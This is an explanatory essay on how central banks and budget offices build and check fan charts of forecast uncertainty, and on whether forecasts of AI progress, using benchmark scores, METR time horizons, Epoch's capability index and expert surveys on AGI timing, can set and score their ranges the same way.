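# Can Forecasts of AI Progress Use Fan Charts? Building, Showing and Scoring Probability Ranges

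## What a fan chart shows and how one is built

A fan chart is a graph of a forecast that uses shaded bands to show how probable different outcomes are. A line shows past values up to the present. From there the bands widen with time, and they are darkest around the values the forecaster thinks most likely. The Bank of England published its first fan chart in February 1996, for UK inflation. Other central banks and budget offices now draw them for economic growth, unemployment, interest rates and government borrowing.

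Forecasters of AI progress, too, increasingly give a range with a probability attached instead of a single date for a new capability or a single score on a test. Can they also adopt the rest of the official forecasters' practice, which is to publish how they set the width of their ranges and routinely check those ranges against what happened? Answering that requires knowing something about how official fan charts are made, which involves more judgement than is apparent from the finished chart.

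### Reading the chart

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% range of 1.1% to 3.7% for inflation two years from now. This is a probability range, or prediction interval, which has a stated chance of containing the outcome. Its ends are quantiles, the values below which a stated share of the probability lies. If the forecaster leaves a 10% chance on each side, 1.1 is the 10% quantile and 3.7 is the 90% quantile. The 50% quantile, or median, might be 2.25. A forecaster who has specified every quantile has a density forecast, a full probability distribution over possible outcomes, from which anyone can read a range for any probability.

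A vertical slice through a fan chart shows the density forecast for one date, with deeper colour where the density is higher. Under the forecast, inflation has an 80% chance of falling inside an 80% band at any single date, but the chance that it stays inside the band at every date is usually lower.

One outcome can't show whether such a forecast was good. If inflation comes in at 4.2%, that may be the one case in five that the forecaster expected to fall outside the 80% range. But over twenty such forecasts, about sixteen outcomes should fall inside their 80% ranges. The share of outcomes that fall inside is called coverage. Calibration is the broader agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so a calibrated forecaster's 50% ranges should also contain about half the outcomes.

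A forecaster can be calibrated and still be nearly useless. If inflation has stayed between 0% and 8% in four years out of five, a forecaster could give that as the 80% range every year and, in an unchanging economy, get the coverage right without telling anyone anything new. A better informed forecaster can give narrower ranges, a quality called sharpness. Sharpness counts in a forecaster's favour only if the ranges are also calibrated.

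### The Bank of England's method

From 1993 the Bank published its inflation forecast as a line with a shaded area extending one average absolute error (the average size of past misses, ignoring their direction) above and below it. *The Inflation Report projections* (Britton, Fisher and Whitley, February 1998) explains that the Bank stopped doing this because readers concentrated on the line and made too much of small changes in it, and because many mistook the edges of the shading for upper and lower limits. The econometrician Kenneth Wallis pointed out in *Contribution to Panel Discussion* (2007) that if forecast errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a band of one average absolute error on each side holds only 57% of outcomes.

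The fan chart still started from the central projection. Bank staff and senior officials (from 1997 the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates) agreed on key assumptions about the economy, and the staff ran these through an economic model. The Bank treated the result as the mode of the distribution, the most likely value. It also assumed interest rates would stay where they were, so the fan left out uncertainty about the Bank's own future decisions.

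The staff based the initial width of the fan on the Bank's forecast errors over the previous ten years. The committee then decided whether the next two years looked more or less uncertain than those ten. Britton and colleagues warned that forecasters nearly always feel that the present is unusually uncertain. To change the width, the committee raised or lowered the variance of particular economic shocks, and the staff used the model to work out how this changed the variance of inflation.

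Estimating the skew took the most work. In 1997 several British building societies became banks and paid windfalls to their members. The Bank's central view was that households would spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but it thought this estimate was much more likely to be too low than too high. For each lopsided risk of this kind, the staff put a plausible alternative assumption into the model and recorded how far the inflation forecast moved, and the committee gave the alternative a probability. For example, an alternative that added one percentage point to inflation and had a probability of 20% would contribute 0.2 points. The staff added up the contributions from all the lopsided risks. The total is a probability-weighted average of departures from the central projection, so the Bank took it as the gap between the distribution's mean and its mode, which was its measure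 of skew.

These choices fix the whole distribution. The staff calculated it for one year and two years ahead and interpolated for the quarters in between. To draw the bands at each date, they placed two points at the mode and moved them outwards, one on each side, keeping both at the same probability density, until the points enclosed 10% of the probability. This was the darkest band. They continued outwards to 20%, 30% and so on, up to 90%. The remaining 10% lies in the white space outside the fan. Britton and colleagues noted that readers commonly misunderstand this.

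The committee then looked at the result and could send it back if the shape did not match its own view of the risks. So the Bank's fan is a committee's belief, anchored to past errors but free to depart from them. Britton and colleagues saw a benefit in this, since the Bank kept a record of every decision behind the chart and could later work out which ones had gone wrong. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, are less kind and write that the charts "blurred" past errors and judgement. Both are fair. The Bank may know why a band is wide, but a reader who sees only the chart can't tell how much of the width comes from the record and how much from the committee. (The Bank has since turned towards scenarios, after a 2024 review by the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke.)

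### The two-piece normal distribution

A bell curve is symmetric, so it can't represent lopsided risks. The Bank therefore used a two-piece normal distribution. *The Two-Piece Normal, Binormal, or Double Gaussian Distribution* (Wallis, 2014) sets out its history and properties. The distribution goes back to a book by the German psychologist Gustav Fechner, published posthumously in 1897.

Take the left half of a bell curve with standard deviation $s_1$ and the right half of another with standard deviation $s_2$, both peaking at the mode $m$. The narrower curve has the taller peak, so the halves don't meet. Rescaling them until they do gives the density

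$$f(x) = \begin{cases} A\,\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{(x-m)^2}{2s_1^2}\right) & x \le m \\[2ex] A\,\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{(x-m)^2}{2s_2^2}\right) & x \ge m \end{cases} \qquad A = \frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}}{s_1+s_2}$$

where $A$ is the height at the mode. The rescaling also shifts probability from the narrow side to the wide one. The part below the mode holds $s_1/(s_1+s_2)$ of the total and the part above it holds $s_2/(s_1+s_2)$.

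Now take an inflation forecast with $m = 2.0$, $s_1 = 0.8$ and $s_2 = 1.2$, for a committee that sees more risk of high inflation than of low. The height at the mode is about 0.40. The chance that inflation exceeds the mode is $1.2/2.0$, or 60%. The mean is

$$m + \sqrt{2/\pi}\,(s_2 - s_1) = 2.0 + 0.798 \times 0.4 \approx 2.32,$$

so the Bank's skew measure, mean minus mode, would be 0.32.

For the quantiles, write $\Phi^{-1}$ for the quantile function of the standard bell curve, which any spreadsheet has. On the upper side, the value with probability $\alpha$ above it is

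$$x = m + s_2\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{\alpha(s_1+s_2)}{2s_2}\right).$$

Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the median, $2.0 + 1.2 \times 0.210 \approx 2.25$. Setting $\alpha = 0.1$ gives the 90% quantile, $2.0 + 1.2 \times 1.383 \approx 3.66$. On the lower side, the value with probability $\alpha$ below it is

$$x = m + s_1\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\alpha(s_1+s_2)}{2s_1}\right),$$

and $\alpha = 0.1$ gives $2.0 - 0.8 \times 1.150 \approx 1.08$. The central 80% range therefore runs from about 1.1 to 3.7, the range that the forecaster gave earlier.

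The Bank wrote the distribution with different parameters, an overall uncertainty $\sigma$ and a skewness $\gamma$ between −1 and 1, where $\sigma^2 = (1+\gamma)s_1^2 = (1-\gamma)s_2^2$. Outside researchers mistook the published $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, which it equals only when the distribution is symmetric. Wallis (2004), in *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties*, reports that the Bank cleared this up only in the summer of 2003, more than seven years after the first chart. In the example $\sigma$ is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 1.01, so the confusion did little harm, but nobody can properly check a density forecast without knowing exactly which density it uses.

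### Wallis's objection to the mode

The Bank's rule for drawing bands gives an 80% band of 0.97 to 3.54, rather than 1.1 to 3.7. The rule places the ends of each band at points of equal density, which lie the same number of standard deviations from the mode, counted in $s_1$ below it and $s_2$ above it. For an 80% band that number is 1.28. The band is the shortest interval that holds 80% of the probability, but it leaves 8% below and 12% above. A reader who assumes 10% on each side will overestimate the chance of a value below the band and underestimate the chance of one above it. The Bank did not report the split. The darkest band can also mislead readers, because it runs from 1.90 to 2.15 and contains neither the median nor the mean.

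Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, proposed instead a chart of central ranges, with equal probability in the two tails, and argued that choosing the mode makes an unrealistic assumption about the losses from errors. The mode is the best single number for someone who loses the same amount from every miss, whatever its size, but few users of an inflation forecast would be as unhappy with an error of 0.1 points as with one of three. The median is better if losses grow in proportion to the miss, and the mean is better if they grow with its square.

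The Bank chose the mode because, unlike the median, it corresponds to one coherent set of assumptions that a committee can discuss and explain. The difference was usually small. In the 22 one-year-ahead forecasts from August 1997 to November 2002 that Wallis tabulated in the 2004 article, the mean exceeded the mode by 0.075 points on average.

It was not always small, though. The November 1997 forecast had a mode of 2.19% and a mean of 2.72%, on either side of the 2.5% inflation target. Wallis's figures imply a nearly three-in-four chance that inflation would exceed the central projection, and a 55% chance that it would exceed 2.53%, the actual outcome. Anyone who took the central projection as the middle of the Bank's expectations would have thought the Bank expected inflation to fall below its target. Wallis seems clearly right about the presentation. Ranges with equal tails are only slightly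 wider (2.58 points against 2.56 in the worked example), and readers can interpret them without knowing the formula.

### Widths taken straight from past errors

Many official forecasters don't use judgement to set the width of a fan chart. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's independent fiscal forecaster, aims for a median as its central forecast, with a 50% chance of the outcome falling on either side, as it explains in *Do you take a deliberately cautious view in your forecasts*. The bands around the central forecast each cover 20% of the probability and reflect the size and distribution of past official forecast errors.

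The October edition of the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) forecasts UK inflation of 3½% in 2027. Past errors alone imply a one-in-five chance of more than 4½% and a similar chance of less than 2½%, so the 60% range is two percentage points wide. The central forecast for economic growth in 2027 is about 1%, with a one-in-five chance of more than 2¼% and a similar chance that the economy shrinks. Past errors can also determine a fan's skew, as they did for the growth fan in an earlier OBR note, *PSNB fan charts*, which skewed downwards. The note explains how the OBR converted that fan into one for public borrowing, using a rule of thumb for how borrowing responds to growth.

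The US Federal Reserve has an even simpler recipe. For each variable and each horizon, it takes the root mean squared error of past forecasts,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)^2},$$

where $f_i$ is a forecast and $y_i$ the outcome. It draws one band, of one RMSE on each side of the median projection of its policymakers. If errors are unbiased and roughly normal, the band should hold about 70% of outcomes. In the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published in July, the RMSE for growth is 1.7 percentage points for the current year, 1.8 for the next and 2.2 for the one after. A policymaker who projects steady growth of 3% should therefore allow for anything from 1.3% to 4.7% this year and from 0.8% to 5.2% in the third year. For consumer prices the figures are 1.0, 1.6 and 1.4, so a band built from real errors does not have to widen at every step.

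*Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) gives the reasons for basing the ranges on past errors. Past errors show how forecasters did under "field conditions", without hindsight. People's own estimates of their uncertainty tend to be too narrow, often by a lot, even among experts and people warned about the bias. A committee of up to nineteen people would also struggle to agree on a distribution. Each policymaker still gives a judgement, separately from the ranges, on whether uncertainty is higher or lower than in the past twenty years and whether the risks lean up or down. Readers can therefore distinguish the historical record from the policymakers' opinions, which they could not do with the Bank of England's chart.

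The Federal Reserve's policymakers have published projections since 1979, but for a long time these extended no more than a year and a half ahead, and their inflation measure changed several times. Reifschneider and Tulip therefore describe a pool of six sources, including the Congressional Budget Office and two surveys of private forecasters. They found that the sources differed little in accuracy, which justifies using one forecaster's errors to set the width of another's range.

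The method's weak point is its assumption that future errors will resemble past ones, and the width of the range depends heavily on which past period the forecaster picks. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research, a British research institute, also set the width of its inflation forecasts from its own past errors. For most years in Wallis's 2004 comparison, its error record began in 1982 and included a period of high inflation. In October 2001, the standard deviation of its year-ahead forecast was 1.67 percentage points. A year later the institute started the record in 1994 instead, and that change cut the figure to 0.71.

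The OBR had the opposite problem. For its March 2023 forecast it used inflation errors since 2003, most of them from calm years, and its bands for the first year were narrow. Inflation in 2023 was 7.3%, outside the 80% band, according to the OBR's *Presenting uncertainty in our forecasts*. The OBR had warned that the chart probably understated the uncertainty, but its method gave it no way to adjust for this.

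One response is to run an economic model thousands of times with random shocks like those of the past and draw the bands from the results. The OBR did this in the March edition of its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026). It found a one-in-five chance that growth in 2030 will be below −2½% and a similar chance that it will be above 5½%, but said the likelihood of major shocks is very hard to assess. Simulation still requires a record of past shocks, and its results also depend on the model.

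### What the practice relies on

AI forecasters could easily draw a fan chart, but deciding how wide to make the bands is harder, because the widths depend on conditions that official forecasters can mostly take for granted.

The most basic requirement is a stable official statistic. An error is the difference between a forecast and an outcome, so it means little if the definition of the thing measured has changed in between. Even the definition of gross domestic product has changed. American statisticians began to count investment in software in the 1990s and later added other intangibles, so older growth forecasts referred to a somewhat different quantity. Reifschneider and Tulip adjust the outcomes for this before they calculate errors, which they can do because a statistical agency documents each change and its effect.

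Building a fan chart also takes a long record of past forecast errors. The Bank of England used ten years and the Federal Reserve uses twenty. The OBR publishes a database of historical official forecasts among its *Briefing papers* and adds to it after each budget or similar event. Twenty years is enough to show the size of a typical miss and to correct a forecaster who feels more certain than the record warrants, but it is not a large sample for estimating how often rare events happen.

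A record like this grows only if someone regularly publishes forecasts of the same variable at the same horizon. Wallis could assess 22 year-ahead forecasts from the Bank but only seven from the National Institute over a slightly longer period, because the institute forecast only the fourth quarter of each year. Frequent forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, because a shock that spoils one year-ahead forecast also spoils the next few. Successive errors in the Bank's quarterly series had a correlation of about 0.5. Bodies that publish regularly also make a habit of comparing their earlier forecasts with the outcomes. The OBR does this every year, most recently in its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026).

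Finally, the outcome has to become known within a few years, or there are no errors to learn from. The Bank's fan reached about two years ahead, the Federal Reserve's reaches about three and the OBR's five. Over longer periods, the OBR gives no probabilities. Its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) uses scenarios to show how British public debt could change over the next fifty years, and tells readers not to treat them as forecasts.

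## What a fan chart of AI progress would measure

Inflation forecasters can take their vertical axis from an official index. AI capability has none. A forecaster has to pick a substitute, and the choice limits how many years the chart can cover and whether anyone can later say where the outcome fell. These are the main candidates:

| Measure | What a value means | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The share of a fixed set of test tasks that a model gets right | 0% to 100% |
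| Time horizon | The length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate (50% or 80%) | Minutes and hours, no upper limit |
| Composite index | A model's general ability, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks | Points, with an arbitrary zero and unit |
| Revenue | What customers pay for AI in a given period | Money, no upper limit |

Revenue comes closest to an official statistic, since companies count it in money and auditors check the accounts. But it depends on prices and competition as well as model capability, and a price war could reduce it even in a year of rapid technical progress. Revenue is therefore a reasonable measure for forecasts about the AI business, but a poor measure of capability.

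### Scores on a single test

A forecast of a benchmark score is fairly easy to settle if the forecaster names the test, the date and the body that runs the test. The tester matters because different testers give models different supporting software. But most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, as Ho, Denain and colleagues write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. A five-year fan for such a test would stay near the maximum score for most of its length. Very hard tests can't separate weaker models. GPT-2 was much more capable than its predecessor, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems.

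The usable range of scores is often narrower than 0% to 100%. Random guessing scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and errors in the test can keep even a perfect model below 100%. If 6% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94%, so a forecast that scores will pass 95% can be wrong no matter how good models become.

### How METR computes a time horizon

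METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The version of the task suite that METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to make timed attempts at the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this method gave no valid time for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and that METR used an expert's value instead. Each AI model attempts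 each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

METR next fits a curve to the results. It assumes that a model's chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$ is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

and looks for the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight. When $t = h$ the formula gives exactly 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 80% and solving for $t$ gives the 80% time horizon, $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

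The values $h = 12$ hours and $\beta = 0.6$ are close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that METR first measured in February 2026. With these values, the curve gives an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour task. The 80% horizon is $12 \times 0.25^{1/0.6}$, or about 1.2 hours. A forecast of "the time horizon" could be off by a factor of ten just because it doesn't state the success rate.

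### How firm the numbers are

For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, METR reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is about eleven times the bottom. For earlier models, the interval usually ran from about half the estimate to about double it. METR computes these intervals by bootstrapping, redrawing the task families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refitting the curve each time. Most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite.

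A forecaster has to allow for this, because the outcome will be a published estimate. Suppose someone's 80% range for the true horizon runs from half the median to double it. If the eventual measurement is as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.5, the 80% range for the published figure has to extend a factor of about 2.9 each way. (This adds the two variances on a log scale and assumes that the errors are independent and roughly normal there.)

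The estimates also depend on how METR analyses the data. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. The old method included a penalty on large values of $\beta$, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and the suite has no tasks of over 30 hours to constrain the curve beyond that length. To illustrate the effect of the slope, METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better than the real one, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a steeper curve now fitted best.

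Other defensible choices matter about as much. Alternative curves change the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cuts it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public research tasks. METR's rough correction for noise in the human times lowers the horizon by 25% to 40%. Most of these alternatives lower the estimate, but the results generally stay inside the wide confidence intervals.

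The growth rate of time horizons looks more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a post by ErnestScribbler on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. This suggests forecasting the ratio between two horizons on the same task suite rather than a horizon in hours. Changing the suite can still change the ratio. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied annual growth from a factor of 4.6 to a factor of 6.9.

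METR publishes its data, its code and a dated list of changes, so a forecaster can name a version of the task suite and anyone can recompute the outcome. But METR chooses which models to test, and in August 2026 it had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The highest published figure may therefore not belong to the most capable model.

### When the tasks run out

A time horizon has no ceiling in principle, but the tasks used to measure it limit how long a horizon can be measured. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

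The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and open-ended tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. The staff considered none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. Such grades rank models but don't measure how far apart they are, so a forecaster can't draw a fan chart of them directly. A forecaster could chart the share of designs that pass the bar, but that scale would again have a ceiling.

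Even for a single model, the time horizon varies greatly with the kind of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to see and operate a computer screen. At those ratios, a 12-hour horizon on software tasks corresponds to a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes on screen-based tasks. Even within software, tasks of similar length can differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third. A fan chart of the time horizon therefore applies to one mixture of tasks, and a different mixture could move the whole fan up or down.

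### Composite indices

An index built from many benchmarks can outlive any one of them. Ho and colleagues assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows an S-shaped curve,

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a computer can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together. The study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. As long as somebody keeps writing harder tests, the index need never reach a ceiling.

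Capability scores have no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted benchmark scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues gave GPT-5 a capability of about 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a continuously updated version of their measure, fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on that scale, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but calling it 11% more capable than GPT-5 would make no sense. Differences between capability scores are more meaningful, but only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve.

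New results can also change an index's old values, because the index is calculated from all the results together. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models yet do well. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which measures quality for a price index of AI services, handles changing tests by linking older and newer models through ten benchmarks that span both periods, then checks those links for drift. A forecaster who uses an index should at least name the edition that will settle the outcome. With that precaution, an index seems a better choice than any single test for a chart that has to last five years.

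Epoch's index combines several abilities into one number. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the mathematics version of the index but 164 on the software version, below the 167 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

### Tests and real work

People mostly care about AI progress because of what models could do outside tests. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Its two-hour tasks represent what a new hire or freelancer unfamiliar with the project could do in two hours. METR also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole rather than a program scoring it. Companies can also train models on any task that a program can grade. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautioned that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

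*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch also tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, including the two at the top of its index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that 80% time horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own staff's research tasks. That figure is rough, since Naam inferred the METR horizons from Epoch's index, but its direction agrees with METR's own warnings. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated about a test and still mislead readers who take the chart as a forecast of useful work.

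### Choosing the axis

Time horizons have grown by repeated doubling. On an ordinary axis that runs to 16 hours, the whole rise from one minute to one hour fits into the bottom sixteenth. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same height, so steady exponential growth makes a straight line. It also makes a range of "half or double" symmetrical. Around 4 hours, that range runs from 2 to 8 hours, which looks lopsided on an ordinary axis. The Federal Reserve draws its ranges by going one typical error above and below the median. For time horizons, this method could produce negative hours unless the forecaster calculated the errors in logs.

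Equal distances on a logarithmic axis don't necessarily represent equal progress, though. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Percentages need a different transformation. A forecast of 90% with a band of 15 points on each side runs up to 105%, which is impossible. The usual remedy is the logit,

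$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which stretches the scale near both ends. It equals 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. A band of 1.2 logits on each side of 90% runs from 73% to 97%. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite logit, so *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) first moves extreme scores to 0.5% or 99.5%. If guessing earns a share $g$ and errors in the test limit scores to $c$, then $\ln\frac{p-g}{c-p}$ does the same job between the real limits.

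A composite index such as Epoch's already has an S-shaped curve built in and can go on an ordinary axis. In the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly in a straight line. The study also found a close relation between a model's capability, $C_m$, and METR's measure, $\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$. By that formula, a steady rise of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year. Progress in the same models could therefore look gradual on a chart of the index and explosive on a chart of time horizons with an ordinary axis.

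These changes of scale preserve quantiles, because the median of the logs is the log of the median, but they don't preserve modes or means. If the log of the time horizon follows a bell curve with a median of 4 hours and an 80% range from 2 to 8, the mode in hours is about 3.0 and the mean about 4.6. The Bank of England's rule of building outwards from the mode would give different bands depending on whether the forecaster worked in hours or in logs. Wallis's case for bands with equal tails is therefore even stronger here than it was for inflation.

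### Level charts and date charts

Central banks' fan charts show a range of levels for a given date, whereas many AI forecasts give a range of dates for reaching a given level. In spring 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and the public, asked for both. It asked how long the best 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year, and when it would reach eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours in 2030 or earlier.

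Because a record can only rise, both charts can come from one forecast. The chance that the record reaches eight hours by a given date equals the chance that it is eight hours or more on that date. But the ranges have different shapes. Suppose the record is one hour and the target is 16 hours, four doublings away. If each doubling takes six months, the record reaches the target in two years. If each takes four months, it gets there eight months sooner, and if each takes twelve months, it gets there two years later. Ranges for dates therefore tend to have long tails on the late side, and on some paths the record never reaches the target.

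That last possibility matters for LEAP's question on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80%, with a median year of 2047.

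The years are conditional forecasts, which hold only if the event occurs before 2100. To remove the condition, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

| AGI by | If it comes before 2100 | Without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

So AGI has only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, not the even odds a hurried reader might assume the experts gave it. The unconditional median is the year by which the conditional probability reaches $0.5/0.8 = 62.5\%$. That is halfway between the 50% and 75% quantiles, so a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts the median at roughly 2057. An 80% range would end in the year by which AGI has a 90% chance of having arrived, but there is no such year before 2100 because the total probability reaches only 80%.

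A date chart that shows only 2039 to 2065, with 2050 in the middle, leaves out a fifth of the probability. A better chart would plot the cumulative chance as a curve that rises to 80% by the end of the century and label the remaining 20% "not before 2100". LEAP's figures don't show how much of that 20% is for a later date and how much is for never.

The 2057 figure is also only approximate because it combines medians that may come from different people. In a panel of three, one member might give AGI a 95% chance this century with a conditional median of 2035, another 80% and 2070, and the third 40% and 2050. The panel's medians would be 80% and 2050, which again suggest an even-odds date in the 2050s. But the first member's even-odds date would be soon after 2035, the second's would be after 2070, and the third wouldn't reach even odds this century, so the median date would be after 2070.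 To calculate that date correctly, researchers have to work out each respondent's full curve before combining them.

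## Where the width of the ranges comes from

Official forecasters set the width of a fan chart largely from their own past errors. Nobody has twenty years of errors from forecasts of time horizons, because METR introduced the measure only in 2025. Someone forecasting AI progress can instead use errors from forecasts of other technologies, calculate a range from a fitted trend, or ask people how uncertain they are. Each method leaves out different sources of uncertainty, and these can matter more than the ones it includes.

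### Errors borrowed from other technologies

A forecaster without a track record can create one by applying a fixed rule to only the data available in, say, 1975, and comparing the forecast with what happened. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer.

They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost, $y_t$, follows a random walk with drift:

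$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. Shocks are permanent in this model, so after a bad year, costs resume falling from a higher level, with no tendency to return to the old trend line.

To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, take the latest value and add $\tau$ times the average change over the last $m$ years. This can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, and also because the average of a few past years is an imperfect guide to the true drift. The expected squared error, in units of the estimated $K^2$, is

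$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The $\tau$ inside the brackets comes from the new shocks and the $\tau^2/m$ from the misjudged drift. The fraction in front allows for $K$ also being an estimate. With five years of data, the typical error (the square root of this expression) is about 1.5 times $K$ after one year and 7.7 times $K$ after ten. With 33 years of data, the ten-year error falls to 3.7 times $K$, so a short record can double the width of a ten-year fan.

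The formula also lets researchers pool errors across technologies. Many of the cost series had only 15 or 20 yearly values, too few to test a forecasting method one technology at a time. But if each error is divided by the size the formula predicts, errors from all technologies and horizons should follow the same distribution, a Student t, which resembles a bell curve with fatter tails. Farmer and Lafond used past data to make and check 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. At first the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Once they allowed for this correlation, the predicted distribution matched the errors well. But they chose the strength of the correlation to produce that match, so this part of the test is less demanding than the rest.

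The correlation between successive shocks makes a large difference to a forecast. Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their price had fallen by about 10% a year, with a $K$ of 0.15. From these figures, Farmer and Lafond's formula implies a median price of 15 cents in 2030 and an 80% range of 4 to 56 cents. They put the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. If successive shocks were independent, that chance would be just over 1%.

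AI forecasters can copy much of this procedure. They can work in logarithms, replay a simple rule over past data, and pool errors from several measures when each record is short. They should also measure errors on data that were not used to fit the rule. Farmer and Lafond cite earlier studies that found ranges tend to be too narrow when they are based on how closely a model fits its own data.

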